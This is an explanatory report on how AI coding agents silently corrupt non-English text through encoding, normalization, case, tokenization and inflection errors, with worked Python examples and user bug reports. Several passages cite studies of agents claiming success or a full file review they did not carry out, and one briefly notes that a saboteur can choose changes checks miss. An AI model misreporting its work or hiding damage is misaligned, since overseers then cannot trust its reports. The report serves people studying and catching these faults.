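# Silent data corruption by AI agents working in non-English and morphologically rich text

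## What silent corruption is, and why language might matter

Silent data corruption is a change that makes data wrong while the task that caused it appears to have succeeded. Engineers first used the phrase for faults in disks and processors. It also fits some errors made by AI agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps, for example to read and write files or run code. Agents clean spreadsheets, edit documents and count records, and much of the text they handle is not in English. Anyone who oversees this work needs to know whether these errors are more common in other languages, and whether the usual checks catch them as often.

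The owner of an imaginary shop with customers across Europe asks an agent to clean a customer file that has mixed date formats and some duplicate rows. This is an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Clean and prepare messy data*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, offers nearly the same task as a starter prompt. The agent writes a short script. To find duplicates, the script has to treat "José Núñez" and "Jose Nunez" as one person, so it removes accents before comparing names. It then mistakenly saves the names without their accents, so José Núñez becomes Jose Nunez in the cleaned file. The dates now share one format and the duplicates are gone. The file opens, the row count looks right, and the agent reports that the job is done.

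Some names come through unharmed, which makes the damage harder to notice. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, describe the usual way to remove accents, which is to split each accented letter into a base letter and a separate mark, then delete the marks. But Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, does not treat the Polish ł or the Scandinavian ø as a letter plus a mark, so both survive. Someone who sees the ø intact in "Søren" may well stop looking and miss that "Wałęsa" has become "Wałesa", which keeps the ł but loses the mark under the ę.

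A lost accent can matter legally. In 2019 the Brussels court of appeal (Hof van beroep Brussel) considered the case of a bank whose customer software, in use since 1995, could not store the é in a man's name. The court reasoned that the correct spelling of a name is personal data, and that EU data protection law gives the customer a right to have a misspelling corrected, whether or not it harmed him.

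### Silent, as opposed to loud or deliberate

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) summarizes common usage by defining an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the model, and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful here because the model can corrupt a file by writing the wrong word, and the harness can corrupt it by saving the right word in the wrong form.

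Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied cases where the two disagree, which it calls "false success". On a customer-service benchmark, false success made up 45% of failed runs in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could check the result independently.

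Silent corruption overlaps with false success but can be harder to find. A customer eventually notices when a promised refund never arrives. In the shop's file, the agent made the change the owner requested but damaged a column the owner never mentioned, so a check of only the requested change would pass. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on complex documents, describes a similar failure called "destructive editing", in which agents complete a local edit but break formulas, styles or bookmarks in the process. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, likewise found sparse but severe errors in long editing jobs.

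A crash differs from silent corruption because it stops the work and usually leaves a message. A visible error, such as a column of question marks, also differs because anyone who opens the file will notice it. But whether an error is visible can depend on who reads the file. A Spanish speaker will spot a garbled Spanish name at once, while a manager who cannot read Thai may mistake garbled Thai for correct text. This is one reason to suspect that language affects whether errors are detected, as well as whether they occur.

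Sabotage differs from silent corruption in motive, which a damaged file seldom reveals. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) leaves intent out of its definition of a related problem, saying that an agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. Silent corruption can likewise be defined by the state of the data and the absence of any alarm. The distinction between accident and sabotage still matters in practice because a saboteur can choose changes that a check will miss, while the location of accidental damage depends on the software and the spelling. A check that catches most accidents may therefore catch few attacks.

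The results of Smyth and colleagues also give reason to doubt an agent's account of its own work. They ran twelve models on file-review tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs, and counted a file as read if even one distinctive line of it had reached the model. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. OpenAI's starter prompt includes a request for a note listing the rows that Codex changed, removed or could not clean confidently. The request is sensible, but the shop owner should not rely on the note alone. OpenAI also advises keeping the original file and opening the cleaned copy before using it.

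Silent faults can last for weeks, even in a well-tested system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code). The faults went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu runs the system and selected only incidents with a silent phase, so the study doesn't show how often agents in general fail silently.

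### Three families of error

*Damaged characters* come from the way computers store text. A file holds bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode gives each character or combining mark a code point, which is a number from 0 to 1,114,111, according to the Python documentation's *Unicode HOWTO*. An encoding maps code points to bytes. UTF-8, by far the most common encoding on the web, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for é and three for most Chinese characters. Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European text, uses one byte per character and can't represent Chinese. Software that reads bytes under the wrong encoding produces garbled text, called mojibake. For example, é saved as UTF-8 turns into Ã© when read as Windows-1252.

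Agents did not invent this problem. Datafix (2019) traced a damaged surname in a biodiversity dataset that American scientists had compiled in Excel, probably in Windows-1252, then loaded into the statistics program R and exported as UTF-8. In the published file the last letter of "Duriš" had become "U+009A". Windows-1252 stores š as the byte 9A, and somewhere in R, it seems, that byte had turned into the code point with the same number, an invisible control character. The original spreadsheet still had all its letters. (The name should have been Ďuriš in the first place, so the data was already wrong before any software touched it.)

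Even undamaged text can cause errors, because Unicode often has two spellings for one visible character. An é may be a single code point, or a plain e followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, but an ordinary comparison treats them as different, so a program may count one customer as two. Normalization converts such spellings to one form and keeps the accent, so it would have helped the shop's agent with part of its task without damaging anyone's name.

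Diacritics also carry meaning. *Interplay of Machine Translation, Diacritics, and Diacritization* (2024) lists pairs of words that differ only in their diacritics, such as Finnish *käsi* ("hand") and *kasi* ("eight"), and Czech *vína* ("wine") and *vina* ("guilt"). A spell-checker would accept *kasi* or *vina* because both are real words. *FFR v1.1* (2020) gives three examples from Fon, a language of Benin: *tó* ("ears"), *tò* ("sea") and *tô* ("country"), which all become *to* without the marks.

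*Wrong lemmas* are errors in identifying a word's lemma, the form listed in a dictionary. Inflection changes a word's form to mark such things as number, tense or case. The English verb *walk* has four forms, while a Finnish noun has dozens, and its stem may change. For example, *käsi* ("hand") becomes *käden* ("of the hand") and *kädessä* ("in the hand"). An agent that builds a glossary or merges keywords with the same meaning has to map each form to its lemma, a task called lemmatization. If it assigns *kädessä* the wrong lemma, the result is still text in the correct column, so a rule that requires text there will accept it.

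*Wrong counts* leave the least to inspect. Suppose a Finnish clinic asks how many of its notes mention a hand, and the agent searches for *käsi*. The search misses notes that contain only inflected forms such as *käden* or *kädessä*. If the agent reports 41 when the correct total is 97, the clinic can't tell from the number that any notes were missed.

Programs also differ in what they count. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives the example of a short sentence with emojis and lookalike letters in which a person would count eight items. One widely used text-analysis program counted nine, and two others counted thirteen. A model that counts without a program has a further difficulty because it reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text that are often parts of words, rather than whole words or letters. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani,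 Reif and colleagues, 2026) points out that in scripts whose characters take several bytes, a token may hold only part of a character.

Errors in one family can cause errors in another. If an agent damages a character by turning *käsi* ("hand") into *kasi*, a program that then looks up the lemma finds "eight" and counts one fewer occurrence of "hand".

### Script, morphology and resources

At least three properties can make non-English text difficult, and each predicts different errors, though people often treat them as one difficulty. The first is script, meaning whether the language uses Latin letters or something else. The second is morphology. In a morphologically rich language, a single lemma has many inflected forms. The third is resources, meaning how much digital text and how many language tools exist. A language can be difficult in one of these ways without being difficult in the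 others.

| Language | Script | Inflection | Text and tools | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese characters | Very little | Plentiful | Encoding faults; disputed word counts, since the script puts no spaces between words |
| Finnish | Latin | Rich | Good | Wrong lemmas and missed matches |
| Russian | Cyrillic | Rich | Plentiful | Encoding faults and missed matches, with good tools for finding them |
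| Fon | Latin with tone marks | Little | Scarce | Lost marks that change the word |
| Xhosa | Latin, almost no accents | Rich | Scarce | Wrong lemmas and missed matches, with few tools for finding them |

Xhosa's ordinary spelling uses the same letters as English, so an encoding mistake that ruins a Russian file would usually leave a Xhosa file untouched. Searching for a single word form would work badly in both languages. Text in Latin script is also at risk of damaged characters when it goes beyond the unaccented letters that English uses, as the name José Núñez does.

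Researchers disagree somewhat about how much morphology matters once the other two factors are accounted for. Early studies found that language models did worse on richly inflected languages. In a survey of the field, Shani and colleagues argue that much of this comes from design choices, such as how a model splits words into tokens and how much text in each language it was trained on. When researchers even out these factors, the gap shrinks a good deal. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026), a study of programs that analyse sentence structure, controlled for the amount of training text and found that morphological complexity still added some difficulty. But the effect was modest and depended heavily on Xhosa, and the study's measure of complexity really measured how varied the vocabulary was.

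The survey is probably right about models. Its conclusion is less reassuring for someone using an agent today, because that agent is limited by its current tokens and training data. The conclusion also doesn't extend to the agent's tools. An exact search for *käsi* will miss *kädessä* however well the model has learned Finnish. Limited language resources also make the agent's work harder to check. According to the parsing study, many of the languages it covers still lack robust lemmatizers, which one would want for testing an agent's lemmas.

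### What slips through

Overseers should care most about the errors that remain after checking:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a check or a reviewer flags. To see how it combines with the error rate, suppose an agent damages 1% of records in English and the checks catch 90% of the damage, leaving 0.1% of records wrong. In another language, suppose the agent damages 3% and the checks catch 60%, leaving 1.2% wrong. That is twelve times as many, because the agent makes three times as many errors and each error is four times as likely to go undetected (40% against 10%).

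Neither rate on its own would have revealed this. A test of the agent alone would show a threefold gap. A log of caught errors would be even more misleading. It would include 0.9% of records in English and 1.8% in the other language, so a manager reading it would think the problem was only twice as bad in the other language.

A single detection rate can also hide which kinds of error go undetected. If the invented 3% consists of lost accents in 2% of records, of which the checks catch 80%, and wrong lemmas in 1%, of which they catch 20%, the overall detection rate is still 60% and 1.2% of records still have undetected errors. But wrong lemmas, though rarer, account for two thirds of those undetected errors. Where the evidence allows, it is therefore worth estimating the error rate and the detection rate separately for each family of error and each language.

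Reasoning from how software works can prove that a given operation will damage a given text, but not how often agents perform that operation. Bug reports show that a failure happened in a real product, but they cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many users never noticed the failure or never reported it. Controlled experiments measure error rates for the models and tasks tested, and studies of reviewers measure detection rates, often for errors the researchers planted. Records of human review and official testing show which languages anyone has examined. No known study tracks errors from an agent's edit through to a reviewer's verdict in several languages, so any estimate of how often agents make errors that reviewers miss has to combine error rates from one set of studies with detection rates from another.

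## Errors that follow from how software stores and matches text

Some silent errors are predictable without running an agent, because the rules of Unicode and of the programming language determine what a given operation does to a given piece of text. The examples here mostly use Python, which agents often write data-cleaning scripts in.

### From é to Ã© and back

UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. In the Windows-1252 encoding, those bytes stand for Ã and ©, so a program that reads a UTF-8 file as Windows-1252 shows "José" as "JosÃ©".

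The file is still intact at this point, but saving it as UTF-8 corrupts it. The program now holds two characters in place of one, and it writes each as two bytes: C3 83 for Ã and C2 A9 for ©. After that, even a program that reads the file correctly will show "JosÃ©", because those are the characters in it. If another script repeats the mistake, the four bytes become eight and the name becomes "JosÃƒÂ©".

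The garbled name still holds all the original information. Each byte became a distinct character, so a repair script can reverse the steps by encoding "Ã©" as Windows-1252, which gives C3 A9 again, and reading those bytes as UTF-8. The repair works only if every garbled character survives. The Italian word *città* ("city") ends in à, which UTF-8 stores as C3 A0. In Windows-1252, A0 is a non-breaking space, so the garbled word ends in one. Trimming spaces from the ends of cells is a very common cleaning step, and Python's trimming function removes non-breaking spaces too. That leaves "cittÃ", which the script can't repair because C3 on its own is not valid UTF-8.

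Other conversions destroy information at once. ASCII has only 128 characters, including the unaccented English letters. If a script writes text as ASCII and tells Python to replace whatever does not fit, é, ú and ñ all become "?". The Russian names Анна (Anna) and Иван (Ivan) both become "????", and a script that removes duplicates would then treat them as one customer. Information can also be lost when a program reads a file, because Python can replace bytes that are invalid in the chosen encoding with the character � (U+FFFD). Once a program saves that character, the file is valid UTF-8 again. The � marks where the error occurred, but every unreadable byte becomes the same symbol, so the letter can be recovered only from the original file.

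Through version 3.14, Python's default encoding for reading files depended on the operating system, according to the tutorial site Real Python. If a script did not name an encoding, Python used the system's own older encoding on Windows, Windows-1252 in the site's table, and normally used UTF-8 on Linux and Mac computers. Version 3.15 uses UTF-8 by default everywhere. Under the older versions, a script that an agent wrote and tested on Linux could garble the same file on its owner's Windows machine, with no error message.

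Whether there is a message depends, oddly, on the letters in the file. Windows-1252 assigns no character to five of its 256 bytes (81, 8D, 8F, 90 and 9D), and Python stops with an error when it reaches one. Python's *codecs* documentation states that encodings of this type can decode any sequence of bytes, which is slightly too broad. UTF-8 uses the byte 81 in the capital letter Á, so a customer file with an Álvarez in it crashes the script, while a file with only José Núñez goes straight through. Russian text of any length will almost certainly crash, because the common letters с and я end in 81 and 8F. Most Hindi text will crash as well, because the sign that joins two consonants ends in 8D. The Turkish and Finnish alphabets have no letter that uses any of the five bytes, so words in those languages pass silently. (Punctuation can still stop the script, since the curly closing quotation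 mark ” ends in 9D.)

Finnish is at greater risk of this error than Russian, so a language's distance from English is not a reliable guide to how much silent damage to expect.

A deliberate and correct conversion can cause trouble too. Microsoft's *How various git diff viewers represent file encoding changes in pull requests* (2024) follows a file with the line "It costs £1." In Windows-1252 the pound sign is the single byte A3, and in UTF-8 it is C2 A3. If an agent edits one line of such a file and saves the whole as UTF-8, every pound sign changes on disk, and a program that still expects Windows-1252 will show "Â£1". A person approving the edit usually looks at a side-by-side view of the old and new versions. Microsoft's article compares four of these. The command-line tool and GitHub both show that the line changed. Azure DevOps reports a difference only in whitespace and then displays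 no change, and Visual Studio reports "0 changes" in a file it has marked as modified. (A reader replied that Azure DevOps sometimes lists the old and new encodings above the text.)

### Scripts that carry on after an error

Suppose the shop's customer file comes from an old program that stored it in Windows-1252, and the agent's script opens it as UTF-8. The file stores é, ú and ñ as the bytes E9, FA and F1, which are not valid UTF-8 in those positions. Python handles them according to its `errors` setting, and the *codecs* documentation defines the options.

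| Value of `errors` | What the script gets for "José Núñez" | Is the name recoverable from that? |
|---|---|---|
| `strict` (the default) | An error, and the script stops | The file is untouched |
| `replace` | Jos� N��ez | No |
| `ignore` | Jos Nez | No |
| `backslashreplace` | `Jos\xe9 N\xfa\xf1ez` | Yes, for someone who knows the codes |
| `surrogateescape` | Special code points that stand for the three bytes | Yes, saving with the same setting restores the bytes |

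Python's `ignore` error handler drops characters it can't convert and lets the program "continue without further notice", in the documentation's words. Instead of crashing, a script can record a customer named José Núñez as Jos Nez. The script finishes, the row count is right, and every cell contains ordinary letters, so the error is easy to miss.

The safest option for editing, `surrogateescape`, is also the least familiar. Debian's *unicode.rst*, a copy of the Python project's guide to Unicode, recommends it for changing the ASCII parts of a file whose encoding is unknown. Its stand-in code points turn back into exactly the original bytes on saving. If the programmer forgets the setting when saving as UTF-8, Python raises an error instead of failing silently.

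A script can also get rid of the error by decoding the file as Latin-1, an older relative of Windows-1252. Latin-1 maps each of the 256 possible bytes to the code point with the same number, so decoding never fails, whatever the file contains. This happens to give the right result for the shop's file, because both encodings use the same bytes for é, ú and ñ. They differ for bytes 80 to 9F, where Windows-1252 has characters such as š and € and Latin-1 has invisible control codes. The damaged surname that Datafix traced, with "U+009A" in place of š, has the form that this difference would produce.

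Falling back on Latin-1 does the most damage when a file is nearly all UTF-8. Suppose a file of 10,000 customers contains one Latin-1 row pasted in from an old spreadsheet. A script that tries UTF-8 first and falls back on Latin-1 after an error will fail on that row and then read the entire file as Latin-1. The pasted row comes out right, but every other accented name turns into mojibake. Rows in unaccented English look the same as before. The original error was useful because UTF-8's multi-byte characters follow a pattern that text in another encoding seldom matches by chance, so an error is good evidence that the encoding is wrong. Latin-1 gives no such evidence because it accepts every byte as valid.

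There is little evidence on how often AI-written code does any of this. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran Pylint, a program that flags suspicious patterns in Python code, on 285,249 functions that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had written from short descriptions. Pylint raised 14,312 warnings about code that opened a file without naming its encoding, or about one for every twenty functions, though presumably most of the functions open no file. But the model dates from April 2023, and the omission does no harm where the default encoding is right. The study did not count uses of `errors="ignore"`.

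Programmers also leave out the encoding when they open files. *PEP 597*, a proposal to have Python warn them about the omission, found that 489 of the 4,000 most downloaded Python packages had non-ASCII characters in their description file. Of those 489, 82 would not install from source on a system whose default was ASCII, though these failures were visible rather than silent. The version of the proposal on Python's website still calls it a common mistake to open a UTF-8 file without naming the encoding.

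*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) provides the nearest evidence about suppressed errors. Parris wrote a scanner for code that hides its own failures and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched for programming language and size. The scanner found 263 problems with exception handling in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. (An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless other code catches it.) An earlier comparison of 300 files on each side found 61 and 43, almost the same ratio. Parris suspects the cause is training in which human raters penalize crashes more than wrong results.

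Parris's explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it, and the excess did not appear in every check. The human files had more problems with background tasks, 96 against 80, and several other checks came out about even. The scanner also works from fixed rules, and Parris notes that some of what it flags will be intentional. The main weakness for this report is that `errors="ignore"` raises no exception, so a search for swallowed exceptions may miss it. No known study counts how often agents choose that setting or fall back on Latin-1. If Parris is right about the incentive, one would expect both.

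### Tokens that end partway through a character

In the errors described so far, the model only chose a bad setting. But a language model can also write faulty text itself, because it writes tokens and some tokens contain only part of a character.

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model's vocabulary contains even one token whose bytes are not well-formed UTF-8, then some sequence of tokens from that vocabulary joins into a string that is not well-formed UTF-8. This possibility cannot be eliminated while such tokens remain in use.

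A sequence may consist of a single token, so the ill-formed token t by itself belongs to S, but t is not in W.

The theorem covers nearly every current design. Many models, including OpenAI's since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3, use what Firestone and colleagues call byte-level tokenizers, in which any string of bytes may serve as a token. Others, such as Mistral's models and the first three generations of Google's Gemma, require whole characters but keep a reserve of single-byte tokens for characters missing from the vocabulary. A single byte such as E0 is not valid UTF-8, so the theorem covers these models too. The practical risk probably differs, because models with a reserve split only rare characters. The paper's example is ꙮ, a many-eyed letter o from a single fifteenth-century manuscript, which Gemma 3 splits into three single-byte tokens while keeping the ordinary Cyrillic letters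 around it whole.

The theorem shows only that building a vocabulary from valid text does not guarantee that a model's output will be valid UTF-8. It concerns the sequences that a vocabulary allows, and a trained model gives most of them almost no probability. After the first two bytes of a Hindi letter, a competent model will nearly always produce the third. A harness could also forbid any token that would make the text invalid.

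A second result in the same paper matters more in practice, because it can damage text that the model wrote correctly. Let D be the operation that turns bytes into characters and puts � where it cannot. The Hindi letter अ has the bytes E0 A4 85, and one of OpenAI's vocabularies splits it into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. Joining the bytes first and converting afterwards gives

D(E0 A4 85) = अ

but converting each token as it arrives and then joining the results gives

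D(E0 A4) followed by D(85) = ��

Converting a sequence of tokens to text in pieces and joining the results can produce different text from converting the whole sequence at once. Programs that show a reply while the model is still generating it convert tokens in pieces, and Firestone and colleagues trace garbled output in several widely used model servers to this cause.

Their examples show that whether a character is split between tokens depends on both the language and the vocabulary. The opening of the Rigveda, written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, comes to twelve tokens, and the fifth ends two bytes into the letter न. If a program converts the first five tokens and the last seven separately, that letter is lost. A line of Serbian in Cyrillic has no split characters under a Qwen vocabulary, so converting it piece by piece gives the right text. Unaccented English can't have the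 problem because each of its characters is a single byte, which can't be split between tokens.

The usual remedy is to hold back the last few bytes until they complete a character. Python has decoders that do this, and its Unicode guide recommends the same approach for reading a large file in blocks of, for example, 4,096 bytes, because a block can also end in the middle of a character. This doesn't help if the model never finishes the character.

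*Less Is More* (2026), a report on building a word game around a small model that runs on a phone, describes output that may have come from such a split. The model sometimes returned the replacement character � inside a word, and the app's parser rejected the whole reply. The report attributes this to a token boundary in the middle of a character. Its example is *gato* ("cat") with a � between "ga" and "to", which is puzzling because every letter in *gato* takes only one byte. The error was noticeable only because the parser rejected the reply. The replacement character is valid Unicode, so another program might have stored the corrupted word as it was.

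### Text that looks the same and compares as different

The two spellings of é are a mild case of a wider problem. The Vietnamese letter ệ carries two marks and has five Unicode spellings: one code point for the whole letter, ê plus a dot below, ẹ plus a circumflex, or a plain e followed by both marks in either order. "Việt Nam" has eight code points when composed and ten when fully decomposed. The difference in length is greater in Korean, because every syllable block decomposes into its letters. The word 한국 ("Korea") has two code points when composed and six when decomposed.

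Suppose 100 rows of a table contain "Việt Nam", and 40 of them came from a source that writes decomposed text. A count by country will print two lines whose country names look identical, one with 60 rows and one with 40, and someone may well notice the duplicate. If the agent instead searches for the composed form and reports 60 customers in Vietnam, nothing in the result looks wrong. Debian's copy of the guide gives a function of a few lines that prevents this by normalizing both strings before comparing them.

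Normalization can corrupt text if a script saves the result over the original. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), a set of coding tasks by programmers who are native speakers of ten languages, includes a task about fitting Japanese log lines into a narrow display. Unicode has two code points, U+FA19 and U+795E, for two versions of the kanji that means "god", and normalization replaces the first with the second. The task requires only reformatting, so this replacement corrupts the text. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to NFKC, but NFC, a milder common form of normalization, makes the same replacement. NFKC also corrupts numbers in any language, including English, because it turns a raised ² into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102". A script should compare normalized copies and leave the stored text unchanged.

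Case conversion causes a different kind of mismatch. Programs often convert text to lower case before comparing it, so that "Street" matches "STREET". Turkish has two letters i, one with a dot (İ, i) and one without (I, ı). Python's `lower()` function follows the general Unicode rule and converts I to i, but the correct Turkish letter is ı. This sometimes produces a different word, as when DIŞ ("outer") becomes *diş* ("tooth"). Python also converts İ to an ordinary i followed by a separate combining dot, so the lower-case version of İSTANBUL has nine code points and does not match "istanbul".

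Python has a stronger function, `casefold()`, for comparing text without regard to case. It converts the German ß to ss, so "Straße" matches "STRASSE", but it has no Turkish rule either. One task in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* is to find duplicate usernames in a Turkish customer database. The intended solution normalizes the names, explicitly converts the two pairs of i, and then calls `casefold()`. Six leading models from early 2026 made a total of 30 attempts at this task, and fewer than a third of the attempts passed. Kim and colleagues suspect that tasks like this are hard because the default tools get them wrong, so the model has to supply the rule itself.

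### Where a word begins and ends

Many programs count words with the pattern `\w+`, which matches an unbroken run of "word characters". In Python's standard `re` module, these are letters, digits and the underscore. The module excludes combining marks, although Unicode's guidance for such patterns includes them.

The Hindi word हिन्दी ("Hindi") consists of six code points, which are the consonants ह, न and द and three combining marks (two vowel signs and the sign that joins न to द). The pattern `\w+` in Python's built-in `re` module doesn't match combining marks, so it splits the word into ह, न and द and drops the marks. Word counts are then too high, and a search for हिन्दी in the resulting list finds nothing.

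The machine-learning library scikit-learn makes the opposite error and drops text. Its default pattern accepts only runs of at least two word characters, which sensibly skips the English "a" and "I". None of the three pieces of हिन्दी is that long, so the whole word disappears. The name भारत ("India") has its only vowel sign after the first letter, so the fragment रत survives. The word घर ("house") has no marks and stays whole. A frequency table for a Hindi document would therefore omit some words and mix whole words with fragments, all in convincing Hindi script.

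These faults can build on each other. By default, scikit-learn converts text to lower case before splitting it into words. Lowercasing "İstanbul" produces an "i" followed by a separate dot. The splitting step then breaks the word at the dot, discards the lone "i" and records "stanbul", even though both steps work as documented. Decomposed Vietnamese text breaks in the same way, so "Việt" becomes "Vie" and "t".

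Cutting text to a fixed length causes the same problem. Python's `len()` counts code points, so a script that shortens entries to five "characters" will cut the last vowel sign from हिन्दी ("Hindi"). The result, हिन्द ("Hind"), is an old name for India, so a spell-checker is unlikely to flag it.

### Inflected words in a small corpus

An exact search can miss inflected forms even when the encoding is right, the text is in one normal form and the program finds every word boundary. The Finnish clinic's search for *käsi* missed them in this way. Turkish builds such forms by adding suffixes, so *ev* ("house") becomes *evler* ("houses") or *evde* ("in the house").

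An AI agent is given nine invented notes from an estate agent's files, in Turkish and in English, and has to count those that mention a house.

| | Turkish | English | Mentions a house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ev büyük. | The house is big. | Yes |
| 2 | Evler eski. | The houses are old. | Yes |
| 3 | O evde. | She is in the house. | Yes |
| 4 | Evim uzak. | My house is far away. | Yes |
| 5 | Evin fiyatı yüksek. | The price of the house is high. | Yes |
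| 6 | Evden çıktı. | He left the house. | Yes |
| 7 | Evet, bahçe var. | Yes, there is a garden. | No |
| 8 | Sevgi aradı. | Sevgi called. | No |
| 9 | Devlet arazisi. | It is state land. | No |

The correct count is six in both languages. Three simple searches, all of which ignore the difference between capital and small letters, give these results:

| Search | English, "house" | Turkish, "ev" |
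|---|---|---|
| Whole word only | 5 | 1 |
| Any word that starts with it | 6 | 7 |
| The letters anywhere | 6 | 9 |

The whole-word search misses one English note, the one with "houses", and five of the six Turkish notes. Searching for the letters *ev* anywhere finds all six Turkish notes, but also matches *evet* ("yes"), *devlet* ("state") and the woman's name Sevgi ("love"). Searching for words that start with *ev* returns seven results, the correct six and *evet*. In a larger file, it would also match *evli* ("married").

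Like the clinic's 41, none of these figures looks wrong by itself. Comparing two searches is more informative. Counts of one and nine strongly suggest that neither is reliable, while counts of five and six would lead most people to check the extra note. An agent could run both searches with little effort.

A programmer could get the right count for these notes by listing five suffixes, *-ler*, *-de*, *-im*, *-in* and *-den*. But Turkish suffixes stack, as in *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), so a list that covers every combination would have to encode the grammar of Turkish nouns.

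In Finnish the stem can change as well. *Katu* means "street", but "on the street" is *kadulla*, with a d in place of the t. A search for the letters "katu" finds *katuun* ("into the street") but misses *kadulla*, *kadun* ("of the street") and *kadut* ("streets"). It also finds *katumus* ("remorse"). Allowing either t or d finds the missing forms but still doesn't give a correct count, because *kadun* can also mean "I regret". A lemmatizer, or a model that processes the whole sentence, can try to tell the two meanings apart from context, which an exact search can't do. Tests are needed to show how well models do this.

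These nine notes were chosen to illustrate the problem, and another nine could show it in English. A search for "house" also matches "greenhouse" and "household", a search for "cat" matches "category", and a search for "mouse" misses "mice". The difference is one of degree. An English noun usually has a singular, a plural and perhaps a possessive, so a programmer can list its forms from memory, but a Finnish noun has dozens, too many to list that way.

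### What English escapes, and what remains unknown

Encoding mistakes rarely damage English text because its letters are all in ASCII, which UTF-8, Latin-1 and Windows-1252 store as the same bytes. A script can choose the wrong one of these encodings and still return the text intact, so testing it on ASCII-only English text doesn't show whether it handles encodings correctly.

Few English files are pure ASCII. Word processors put a curly apostrophe in "don’t", which becomes "donâ€™t" when a program reads UTF-8 as Windows-1252. Many files also contain pound signs, euro signs or names like José. Emoji cause many of the same problems as Hindi. Di Cristofaro shows that one emoji of two women kissing consists of eight code points. Firestone and colleagues asked a model to answer 100 tweets with a single emoji each, using a program that forces output to follow a grammar. The program crashed on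 all 100 tweets when it checked characters, and on none after they rewrote it to check bytes. Converting English text to lower case also causes errors, because it merges "US" with "us" and "IT" with "it".

Nearly every family of error in this section also occurs in English, but the share of text exposed to it varies by language. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent converts text to ASCII with `errors="ignore"` in one job out of a hundred, whatever the language. This might alter a few names in an English customer list, but it would alter a large share of the names in a Spanish list and delete every name in a Russian one. An agent that made this mistake equally often in every language would therefore still do far more damage outside English.

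That argument depends on how often files go wrong, which no documentation states. Estimating this would require knowing how often agents choose the faulty operation for a given text, and how often they notice and correct the result. Either rate could be higher or lower depending on the language. A model may recognize Turkish text and write the special rule for the dotted i, or it may be less careful with a language that was less common in its training data. Similarly, the proof about tokens shows that ill-formed output is possible, but a model might produce it only once in a billion replies.

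Heavier damage can be easier to notice. Anyone who opens a Russian customer list will see at once that every name is missing, but "Jos Nez" (originally "José Núñez") might stay in a Spanish list for years.

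## Bug reports from deployed coding agents

Users of coding agents have reported many cases of agents damaging text, some with the bytes before and after the edit. Documentation gives no figure for how often this happens. Most of the reports here come from the public forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Others concern OpenAI's Codex and Antigravity, a similar product from Google.

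An agent's harness turns a file's bytes into the text that the model receives (the *read path*) and turns the model's text back into bytes (the *write path*). The model never handles the bytes, so a fault on either path can damage a file even if the model makes no mistake.

### A dash in a Russian project

A fault on the read path turned up in a project with Russian text and long dashes, which dimskraft, in *Unicode on Windows is glitching*, had opened in Cursor 3.14.27 on Windows 10. (That version came out after July 2026.) The files were in UTF-8, but Cursor's file-reading tool decoded them as Windows-1251, the older Windows encoding for Cyrillic. The user tested it with a single line:

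| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Bytes in the file | 61 20 E2 80 94 20 62 |
| What they mean in UTF-8 | a — b |
| What the model received | a вЂ” b |
| What the file contained after an edit to that line | a - b |

UTF-8 stores the dash as three bytes, and Windows-1251 has a character for each byte, so the model saw three odd characters instead of a dash. Russian words were garbled too. For example, Заголовок ("heading") reached the model as Р—Р°РіРѕР»РѕРІРѕРє. After the edit, the line had a hyphen where the dash had been, a change nobody had asked for. It is unclear from the report whether the model or the editing tool produced the hyphen, but a model might well replace three odd characters with a hyphen where a dash would make sense.

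Text that the edit did not change was intact after saving. Cursor probably made the same mistake in reverse when it saved the file, since в, Ђ and ” in Windows-1251 are the bytes E2, 80 and 94. Because the two errors cancel out in most of the file, the remaining damage is easy to miss, as dimskraft points out.

The model could not have identified the error from the tool's output alone. Suppose a second file really does contain the characters вЂ”, because some other program garbled it years ago, and the harness reads that file correctly. The model then receives the same text from both files:

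E2 80 94 read as Windows-1251 = вЂ” = D0 B2 D0 82 E2 80 9D read as UTF-8

A capable model may well recognize the pattern as mojibake, but it cannot determine from the text whether it has the first file, which needs no repair, or the second, which does. Rereading the file would repeat the mistake, and the tool had no encoding setting.

A different tool can reveal the problem. In the same session, the agent ran a shell command that printed the dashes correctly. Agents sometimes make use of this. In *StrReplace tool doesn't explicitly handle UTF-8 encoding*, a thread about Cursor's command-line agent, a staff member says that the agent had detected the fault in its editing tool and switched to another program.

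Cursor staff did not confirm the Russian case. They suggested some settings and asked for a sample of the bytes if those failed.

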